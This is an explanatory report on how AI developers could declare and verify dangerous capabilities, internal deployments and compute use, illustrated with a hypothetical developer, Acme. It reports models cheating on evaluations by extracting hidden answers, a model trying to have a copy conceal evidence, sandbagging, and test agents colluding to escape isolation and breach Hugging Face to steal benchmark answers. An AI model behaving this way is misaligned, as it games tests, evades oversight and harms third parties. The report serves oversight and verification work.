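OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk it tracks. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic's system cards use the labels CB-1 and CB-2, which correspond to two thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table compares the two companies' definitions for these risks.

| Level | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | What the company says it will do |
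|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Put strong safeguards in place before release |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its current protections |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new one without human help | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
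| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team | Designing and deploying a new weapon, potentially as harmful as COVID-19, without the rare specialist the team would otherwise need | Extend its current protections to more uses |

Suppose Acme's model, connected to laboratory equipment, could make a known and tightly regulated pathogen without human help. The model would be Critical under OpenAI's definition, but probably only CB-1 under Anthropic's, because CB-2 covers new weapons. The two companies' lower levels are more alike, but they still differ. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic also considers whether the model helps people deploy the weapon.

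The companies' thresholds for AI research differ by a number. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether a model lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Anthropic's equivalent is a doubling of the pace of progress. If AI tripled the pace at both companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold and OpenAI would not have met this test. (Both companies also have an alternative test, which asks roughly whether AI can do the work of their human researchers.)

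A developer may also apply a label out of caution, without having established that the model has the capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, after its models' score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its Astra model. Anthropic likewise said it would treat Claude Opus 5 as CB-1, and it chose the model's protections partly because it judged the model no riskier than an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.

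Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. The company thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A regulator told only that the model was below CB-2 would not have learned either of these things.

The definitions can also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its CB-2 threshold on May 26, about two weeks before it published its judgment on Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one depends on whether a model can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but Mythos 5 might have met the old definition, so a declaration of "below CB-2" should specify the policy version it uses.

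### One model, several scores

Test results are more informative than levels, but the same model can get very different scores depending on how the tester runs and scores the test.

The evaluator METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

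In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave over 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

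Counting cheating as failure makes less sense when testing for a dangerous capability than when testing whether the model can do honest programming work, since finding hidden files and exploiting bugs is much of what a hacker does. A declaration should therefore include the result under each scoring rule, as METR did, and how often the model cheated.

**Test setup** can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, but it shows how much setup can affect a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with different software that preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Getting the higher score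 also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. Astra scored 62.7% with that software, still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that turning on the same two kinds of memory raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, without any change to the model.

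The standard software is reasonable for comparing models from different companies. But anyone misusing a model will pick the setup that works best, so the higher score is more relevant to danger. OpenAI's framework likewise calls for tests with the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

**The version of the model** can change while its name stays the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model. That version was also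 the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally capable and succeeded nine times in total, luck alone would give the newer one at least this large a lead about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of a real improvement. The versions' shared name caused confusion. Epoch AI found that some people who doubted Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks.

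### What would make a result checkable?

Developers could copy the wording of one of AISI's results. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, using up to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. A declaration needs these details and some others. The table shows what Acme might report for a simulated network attack.

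| Entry | Acme's declaration | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint of March 3, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Acme could release a stronger version under the same name |
| Tools and setup | Can run code; keeps its reasoning between steps; no internet | A poor setup could hide what the model can do |
| Compute per attempt | Up to 100 million tokens | A small budget could make the model look weak |
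| Number of runs | 40 attempts, 12 full successes | Acme could report only its luckiest or unluckiest runs |
| Safeguards | Off | A refusal could look like an inability |
| Scoring rule | All 32 steps required; results with and without cheating | Acme could choose the rule after seeing the result |
| Human baseline | Median of 20 hours for five security experts | Nobody would know how hard the task was |
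| Uncertainty | 30% success, with a 95% interval of 17% to 47% | Readers could mistake luck for progress |
| Tester | Acme's staff, then an outside laboratory | Readers couldn't judge the tester's independence |
| Access for repetition | Same checkpoint, tasks and transcripts kept for two years | A verifier would have to trust Acme |

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task makes results comparable over time, but it understates what newer models can do. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Acme should therefore report results at several token limits to show whether its model stopped improving or ran out of tokens.

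Developers that compare models need to declare which safeguards each model had during testing. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a test of whether models go beyond their authorized targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI stated that condition only for Sol, so Astra may not have been tested under the same conditions. Developers that report a rate of 0% also need to declare the number of attempts. No violations in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, while none in 300 would put the rate below about 1%.

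The choice of human baseline can change the meaning of a score. Humans can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, but OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on a different set of games, which looks poor if the baseline is 100% and good if it is 48%. Baselines for long tasks are often weak because measuring them takes experts' time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few experts had attempted those.

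### Can someone else repeat the test?

To repeat Acme's test, a verifier would need the same checkpoint, the same setup and a version of the model without safeguards. The computing cost needn't be a serious obstacle for a regulator, at least with automated tests. A full ARC-AGI-3 run, for example, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Independent access is harder to get. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. OpenAI could still legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator with its own right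 to test models, such as the EU's AI Office, would not need the developer's permission to publish a finding.

Tests that rely on human judgment are also difficult to repeat. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. Most of it came from red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show qualities such as strategic judgment and expert-level ideas. Another team of experts might reasonably disagree with that assessment. To check the decision, a verifier would want the full transcripts and the testers' qualifications and instructions, and would preferably have its own experts score the same transcripts.

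Even a faithful repetition will rarely give exactly the same score, but more runs make a false declaration easier to expose. If Acme declared 3 successes in 10 attempts and a verifier got 6 in 10, the verifier couldn't accuse Acme of lying, because the difference could be chance. If Acme declared 30 in 100 and the verifier got 60 in 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The verifier would then look for a difference in setup, and if it found none, Acme's declaration was probably false.

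The verifier also has to know that the model it tested is the one Acme uses. Baker and colleagues treat checking test results as a separate task from checking that a model and its outputs were generated as claimed. A fingerprint of the tested model's file would help show that Acme uses the same model, but only if someone also checked the fingerprint of the model running in Acme's data centers.

### What tests can't show

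A successful test proves an ability under the test's conditions, but a failed one doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, because people keep finding better ways to use models. Testers also make mistakes. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, though it thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

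When the first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks. The model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first, so the test gave little evidence of its ability to attack the industrial equipment. AISI also cautioned that completing The Last Ones, another simulated network, did not show that the model could attack a well-defended company, because the simulations had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

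A declaration that a capability is absent should describe how hard the testers tried to find it. The claim "Our model can't design a new pathogen" is almost impossible to check. A verifier could check a statement that six specialists each spent 200 hours with a version of the model without safeguards, and that none of them got a workable design. The verifier could also judge whether that was enough effort.

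Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse in a test than it would in real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that this misbehavior was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a future model that appeared to behave well, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

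METR says that ordinary testing before release can't settle this question, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Testers can reduce the problem by reading the model's raw reasoning and by comparing how it behaves in tests with how it behaves when doing work inside the company. OpenAI's framework suggests that if testers can't overcome sandbagging, the company should assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's capabilities. A declaration should say whether testers saw signs that the model recognized it was being tested, and whether they adjusted the result.

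### How much should be public?

Some evidence about dangerous capabilities is itself dangerous. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible could help a terrorist, and a working attack on widely used software could help criminals until someone fixes the flaw. Publishing a test's tasks also weakens the test, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident.

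But secrecy can also hide weak evidence. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarize published results to protect safety or intellectual property, and Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports. Outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result. Anthropic partly addresses this in its policy by aiming for independent external review of those reports. It also says there that it can't yet specify in advance which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a critic might suspect it of choosing the tests after seeing the results.

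In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that developers state some of this before training begins: the capability level they expect, who will test the model, and how much time and support the testers will have. Governments could later compare these plans with what happened. If Acme promised an outside laboratory eight weeks but gave it five days, the regulator would know to treat the results with caution. Belfield would share sensitive details only with trusted recipients such as the developer's own government.

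Most of the entries in the table above are fairly safe to publish. The number of runs, the token budget, the scoring rule and the success rate don't tell anyone how to make a weapon. The regulator would need the tasks and transcripts too, and could let only a few specialists with security clearance see the most hazardous ones. It could then tell the public whether it had repeated Acme's test, and whether it got a similar result, without revealing the tasks.

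## What must be declared about how a model is used and released?

Test results would show a regulator what Acme's model can do, but the danger also depends on who is using it, what it can access and how many copies are running. Laws often reduce this to whether the developer has deployed the model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Acme could therefore truthfully declare that it had not deployed a model that thousands of its employees and AI agents were using every day.

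Some duties in both laws cover internal use, including the quarterly summaries that California already collects. Both also call for large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that term.

### Five ways to release a model

The table shows the main forms of deployment. An API (application programming interface) lets customers' software send requests to a model that runs on the developer's chips.

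| Form | What changes about the risk | Can the developer recall the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Few users, but often weaker safeguards and access to the company's own systems | Yes, but the model's work may live on in other systems |
| Selected testers | Vetted users, who may get a version with weaker safeguards | Yes, by ending their access |
| Public service | Many more users, some of them malicious, but the developer controls the tools and filters | Yes, for everyone at once |
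| API | Customers decide which of their own tools and data to connect to the model | Yes, though customers' products may stop working |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards and use the model unobserved | No |

Internal use can be risky even though the users are employees. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give them "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Unlike a public chatbot, an internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

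Switching off an internal model doesn't undo its work either. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned or compromised model could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison its successor's training data. Acme might delete the model but keep using the code and the successor, so a declaration should list the later models that an internal model helped to build.

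If someone discovers that a hosted model is dangerous, the developer can block access until it fixes the problem, but it can't do this once other people have downloaded the weights. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, give the example of BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 from which researchers easily stripped the safety training. Open weights do help with verification, because outsiders can examine the model itself. Since companies use "open source" to mean different things, McKernon and colleagues propose that developers declare separately whether the public can get the weights, the training data and the code.

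### One model, several forms

A model can be in several of these forms at once. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model. Fable is available to the public, with extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company saying Mythos is available only through its "trusted access programs". At launch, these were limited to a set of US organizations, according to tbreak (2026).

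OpenAI similarly limited the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Describing both companies' models as "publicly released" would be accurate but would leave out the versions most useful to an attacker.

Researchers disagree about whether a public model that is also used inside the company counts as internally deployed. Kwon and Casper count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues count any model used for "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Their definition seems better for a declaration, because Acme could otherwise keep its research agents out of the report by selling access to the same model.

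### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into another company. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products.

The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from a server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws to take the answers from its production database.

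METR and Redwood Research (2026) investigated the incident and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them worked together on the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype, so "not deployed" would have been an accurate declaration. But before the test, OpenAI could also have declared in good faith that the models had no internet access and that each agent worked alone, and both statements would have turned out to be false. A declaration about access therefore needs to distinguish what the developer intended from what its logs record.

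Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool logged an alert on June 27, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it.

### What Acme would have to report

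The table derives eight entries from these cases. The figures are invented.

| Entry | Acme's declaration | Change that requires an update | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User groups | 4,000 employees, 60 outside organizations, and the public | A new group gets access | Public product pages; access lists |
| Safeguards | Filters for the public; none for 25 researchers | Acme weakens or removes a safeguard | Outside tests; internal settings |
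| Tools and internet | Web access for customers; software packages only for test agents | A new tool or connection | Network logs |
| Permissions | Agents can edit experimental code but not start training runs | Agents get wider permissions | Access-control records |
| Simultaneous agents | Average of 18,000, peak of 30,000 | The peak doubles | Job logs |
| Inference volume | 80 billion tokens a day internally; 2 trillion for customers | Either figure doubles | Job logs and chip-hours |
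| Use in AI research | Writes and tests code; people review 40% of its changes to training software | A new kind of task, or less human review | Code-review records |
| Modifications | Every fine-tuned version, with a digital fingerprint of its file | A new version enters use | Model files and training logs |

**The number of agents** matters because a description of an agent's permissions doesn't show whether there is one such agent or 30,000. If Acme's 30,000 agents worked around the clock, they would work 720,000 hours a day, the same as 90,000 people working eight-hour days. If one agent in 1,000 ignored its instructions, 30 would be doing so at any given moment. As the July incident showed, agents can also help each other if they find a way to communicate.

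A report on Acme's compute would hardly reveal these agents. Suppose they all used the model with 200 billion active parameters and each wrote 50 tokens a second. The computing required would be:

30,000 × 50 × 2 × 200 billion = 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Even if the chips ran at only 10% of their rated 8-bit speed, that would take about 3,000 of Acme's 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1%. The agents would need more compute to read code and earlier messages, but the total could still fall within the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope auditors can achieve for compute allocation. Acme could therefore double its agents without noticeably changing its published shares.

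Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how many internal deployments were active at once, but decided other information was more important. If a developer can report only four things, they suggest it report which worrying behavior it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards it uses internally, and what share of the changes to its training software a human expert reviews. Only the last is naturally a number. A regulator could learn a lot from these answers about how careful Acme was, but not whether Acme had 300 agents or 30,000.

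**Use in AI research** is particularly hard to judge from a model's public performance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring the effect requires evidence from inside companies. Charnock and colleagues would ask which tasks internal models do, and whether the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days.

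Some of these answers could help competitors. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal models might reveal a new project or push rivals to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators or to outside evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

### Registries and updates

McKernon and colleagues propose a national registry of advanced models. Developers would have to register a model if it took at least 10^26 FLOP or 10^14 tokens to train, or used at least 10^12 active parameters. Models for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity would qualify at 10^23 FLOP. Each entry would give the model's size, its training compute to within 10%, what it does, how open it is, and how the developer monitors it after release. It would also include the release date and whether the model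 is still on the market.

Developers would register a model before public release, not before internal use. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm before then, and note that American drug companies must register new drugs before clinical trials. But they think registering models during development would produce less reliable information and a lot of paperwork for models that never reach the public. The OpenAI prototype never reached the public, so it would not have appeared in the registry.

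Enforcement would have the same gap. McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on outside companies to check that the models they use are registered, and secondarily on fines. But a purely internal model has no outside users to check its registration. New York's register, which covers developers instead of models, doesn't fill this gap either.

Similar versions of a model could share one entry as a "family". A new version would need a full report if it exceeded the best existing one by 20% in size, training compute, data or a measured dangerous capability. This only works if each new version is compared with the last one the developer fully reported. If Acme could compare each version with the one just before it, four increases of 15% would raise training compute by 75% without triggering a report.

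The 20% rule would also miss most of the changes in the table above. Giving a model internet access or removing its filters doesn't add parameters. Developers would have to review their entries twice a year, so a regulator might learn of such a change almost six months late.

The EU's Code of Practice covers more of these changes. Developers must update their Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, and the Code's examples include new tools and more inference compute. But the developer judges what is material. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change may seem minor, but by March the model may be far more capable. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, and large developers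 explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Reports after changes are more informative than scheduled ones, but they are harder to enforce and depend on the developer to notice the change. Numerical triggers would leave less room for argument than the word "significant". For example, Acme might have to report whenever its peak number of agents doubled, or when the total compute it had used for fine-tuning since the last report passed a set limit.

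### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a public release fairly well. They can see which plans and countries a product covers, send it requests that its safeguards should block, and compare the fingerprint of a downloadable model with the declared one. But testing a hosted model can still mislead them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 automatically passed certain high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so someone testing Fable 5's knowledge of biology might have been testing Opus instead.

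Internal use is much less visible. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that economic and strategic incentives may rapidly increase the number of systems that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper note that these systems don't generate the user reports and outside research that can alert regulators to problems with a public product. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion only because it was the victim. If Acme's agents quietly weakened the company's training code, probably only Acme's records would show it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California's quarterly summaries are confidential, so the public won't see those either.

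A verifier also needs to know that the company's records are complete. METR and Redwood Research relied on transcripts from OpenAI, and an earlier report of theirs pointed out gaps in them. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set, which METR and Redwood say greatly strengthened their work. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which left out the June 27 alert. A regulator should be able to choose which dates to examine.

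Outside evaluators have sometimes had deeper access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Tests like these can show whether a declared safeguard works, but not how many agents a company has.

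To check Acme's figure of 30,000 agents, a verifier could compare records from the software that starts the agents, the system that gives them credentials, and the code repository that tracks their changes. Acme controls all three, but to hide 10,000 agents it would have to falsify all of these records consistently.

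## What information reveals a change in scale, and how early?

A report that Acme runs 30,000 agents doesn't show whether it ran 29,000 or 3,000 a month earlier. A verifier can see growth only by comparing reports from different dates, and can see it early only if some reports cover Acme's plans.

Acme could grow in five ways that matter to a regulator. It could get more chips, carry out a larger training run, move compute from customers to research, run its models more, or find a method that gets more capability from the same compute.

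| Change | Earliest declared sign | Warning | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | Expansion plans, with chip orders and power contracts | Months before the chips run | Serial numbers, inspectors' counts |
| A larger training run | Notice of the planned run | Usually weeks before it starts | Job logs, final FLOP total |
| More compute for research | The next allocation report | None | Job records |
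| More inference | The next report of tokens and chip-hours | None | Job logs, power readings |
| More capability from the same compute | A higher predicted test score for the same planned FLOP | Weeks before training, if the developer has to predict scores | Tests of the finished model |

Chips give the longest warning because someone has to order them and find a building and a power supply for them. But more chips don't necessarily mean a larger training run, since Acme may want them for customers. Acme could also keep its total at 300,000 H100-equivalents and still train a model with ten times the compute of its last one, by giving the run more of them or more time.

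A company can move compute to research without any construction. In the earlier example, Acme used 192,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research and 57,000 for most of its customers. If it moved those 57,000 to research, its research compute would rise by 30% and its list of chips would stay the same. Under the reports that Dean and Larsen propose, a regulator would learn of the change about two weeks later.

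### When does a developer know how large a run will be?

EU law gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues try to work out when a developer learns this, and identify six points at which it knows more and more.

| Point | When | What the developer knows | Trade-off for a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Maximum compute available, rough size of the model | Most time to prepare, but very uncertain figures |
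| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, amount of data, preliminary plan | Early notice with basic details, but still a poor compute estimate |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Results from small test runs | A better estimate, but the method may still change |
| 4. Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final settings, reserved chips | High confidence, but little time to prepare |
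| 5. Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Direct evidence, but too late to prevent the spending |
| 6. Training completion | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Final total | The most accurate figure, but too late for prevention |

These times are approximate. Companies reveal little about their planning, so Erben and colleagues partly inferred the stages by reasoning that no company would spend this much money without a plan.

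The study's advice on timing isn't entirely consistent. Its summary recommends a first notice when the developer finalizes its compute allocation, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins", but the main text recommends point 4, which is at most two weeks before. By the study's own timeline, a developer three or four weeks away from training is still running scaling experiments and may change its plans. The summary also says that developers typically know they will exceed the threshold one to three weeks ahead, so some would have to give notice before they were sure.

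A regulator could resolve this by accepting a provisional range at three or four weeks and requiring a firm estimate at point 4. The lapsed American rule covered activities planned for the next six months, so it would often have required a report as early as point 1. Reporting that early was feasible because a company only had to say whether it planned a run above 10^26 operations, not how large the run would be.

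The two-week grace period in EU law matters more than the difference between the recommendations. If Acme became certain three days before training that it would cross the threshold, its notice would be due 11 days after training started. By then, 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization could have performed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

Whether such a delay matters depends on how the regulator would use the notice. Testers who need a month to prepare would still have time, because training takes at least two months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that advance notice could develop into a required risk assessment and eventually into approval by a regulator, as with rocket launches. A regulator that had to approve a run would need the details well before point 4 and would have to accept that some would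 change.

Erben and colleagues propose that the developer report its cluster, expected utilization, number format, estimation method, shortest and longest planned duration, and timeline. These details are enough for a regulator to check the notice before training starts. Suppose Acme reserves 100,000 H100s for 45 to 75 days and expects 40% utilization. The cluster would then perform between 1.5 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so if Acme declared a planned run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the regulator could ask what the remaining cluster time was for.

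Belfield adds that the expected capability should roughly fit the planned compute, duration and dataset. If Acme gives notice of two runs a year apart with the same compute, and expects a much better model from the second, it has probably found a better method. This may be the earliest sign of an efficiency gain that a declaration can provide. It is only reliable if the developer predicts honestly, but the regulator can compare the prediction with the finished model's scores, and a developer that repeatedly predicted too low would attract attention.

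### Baselines, updates and triggers

A baseline declares everything Acme has and does on a fixed date. Regular updates report what has changed since, and event-triggered notices report certain changes before the next update is due. For example, Acme might file a baseline in January and an update every quarter, and also notify the regulator before any run above 10^25 FLOP.

A baseline that is too high can hide later growth. If Acme declared 350,000 H100-equivalents in January but had only 300,000, it could add 50,000 by June and report no growth.

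The interval between updates should depend on how fast developers grow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total compute use twice a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, or doubled about every six months. At that pace, Acme could go from 300,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents between two twice-yearly reports. It would grow by about 40% between quarterly reports and about 12% between monthly reports.

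Event triggers shorten the delay, but a developer can fail to report an event. Regular updates help expose this. If Acme's quarterly total included a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for which it had never given notice, the regulator would know that Acme had broken the rule, and roughly when.

Two reports reveal a change in scale only if Acme measured the same thing in the same way both times. The Acme model described earlier took 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU's guidelines and 1.2 × 10^26 when Acme counted the whole project. If Acme followed the EU's guidelines for one model and counted the whole project for the next, similar model, its declared compute would triple even though the second run was no larger.

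Capability scores have the same problem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured with both the old and new versions of its time horizon test. It estimates that a tenfold gap between two models on the old version would become about a 16-fold gap on the new one, though with only seven models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10.5-fold to 25-fold. Anyone who compared a model's score on the old version with its successor's score on the new one could easily mistake part of the difference between the tests for progress.

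A developer that changes its method can fix this by recalculating its previous figure under the new one, much as companies restate their accounts. For capability tests, Costa recommends running the same set of models through both versions of the test, choosing models that cover the whole range of scores. He estimates that it would take 23 to 31 models to detect a 10% distortion reliably.

A stable method also makes errors less harmful. Suppose Acme misclassifies one large research project in every report, so its reported research share is always 6 percentage points too low. Reports of 58% and then 68% would both be wrong, but they would correctly show a rise of 10 points. If the error could change direction between reports, the same figures could hide a small fall.

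### Balancing Acme's compute for a quarter

A regulator can also use compute accounting to look for growth that Acme hasn't declared. Suppose all 300,000 of Acme's chips are H100s. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, they could perform:

300,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7.776 million ≈ 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose Acme's declared training, experiments and inference add up to 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The unexplained 10% is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost enough for a run at California's threshold of 10^26.

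Unfortunately, this result depends heavily on the assumed utilization.

| Assumed utilization | What the chips could have done | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.9 × 10^26 | Less than nothing: Acme declared more than this |
| 40% | 9.2 × 10^26 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 11.5 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 13.8 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 |

Each percentage point of utilization represents 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold. If the regulator assumed 40% but Acme achieved 50%, Acme could declare 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP of work, finish it in four-fifths of the available chip-hours, and use the rest for a secret run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The balance would still come to zero, because the declared work would equal the total the regulator expected.

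Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier assume a high utilization. But this creates false alarms. If the regulator assumed 50% and an honest Acme managed only 40%, a fifth of its chip-hours, about 130 million, would look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilization achievable in practice and helping less efficient operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. Between rival states, however, such help would mean handing over technology.

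A single utilization figure for the whole company would be especially misleading, because Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and how engineers set it up. Acme would have to declare utilization separately for large training runs, experiments and inference.

They also describe two ways to rely less on an assumed utilization. A verifier could estimate how many operations the chips performed from their measured power use. This is complicated because the energy needed per operation varies with the type of work, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. Chips in training also often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results, so they perform more operations than the developer's formula counts. Alternatively, the verifier could check whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared work. Baker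 and colleagues warn that an operator might fit the declared work into fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern.

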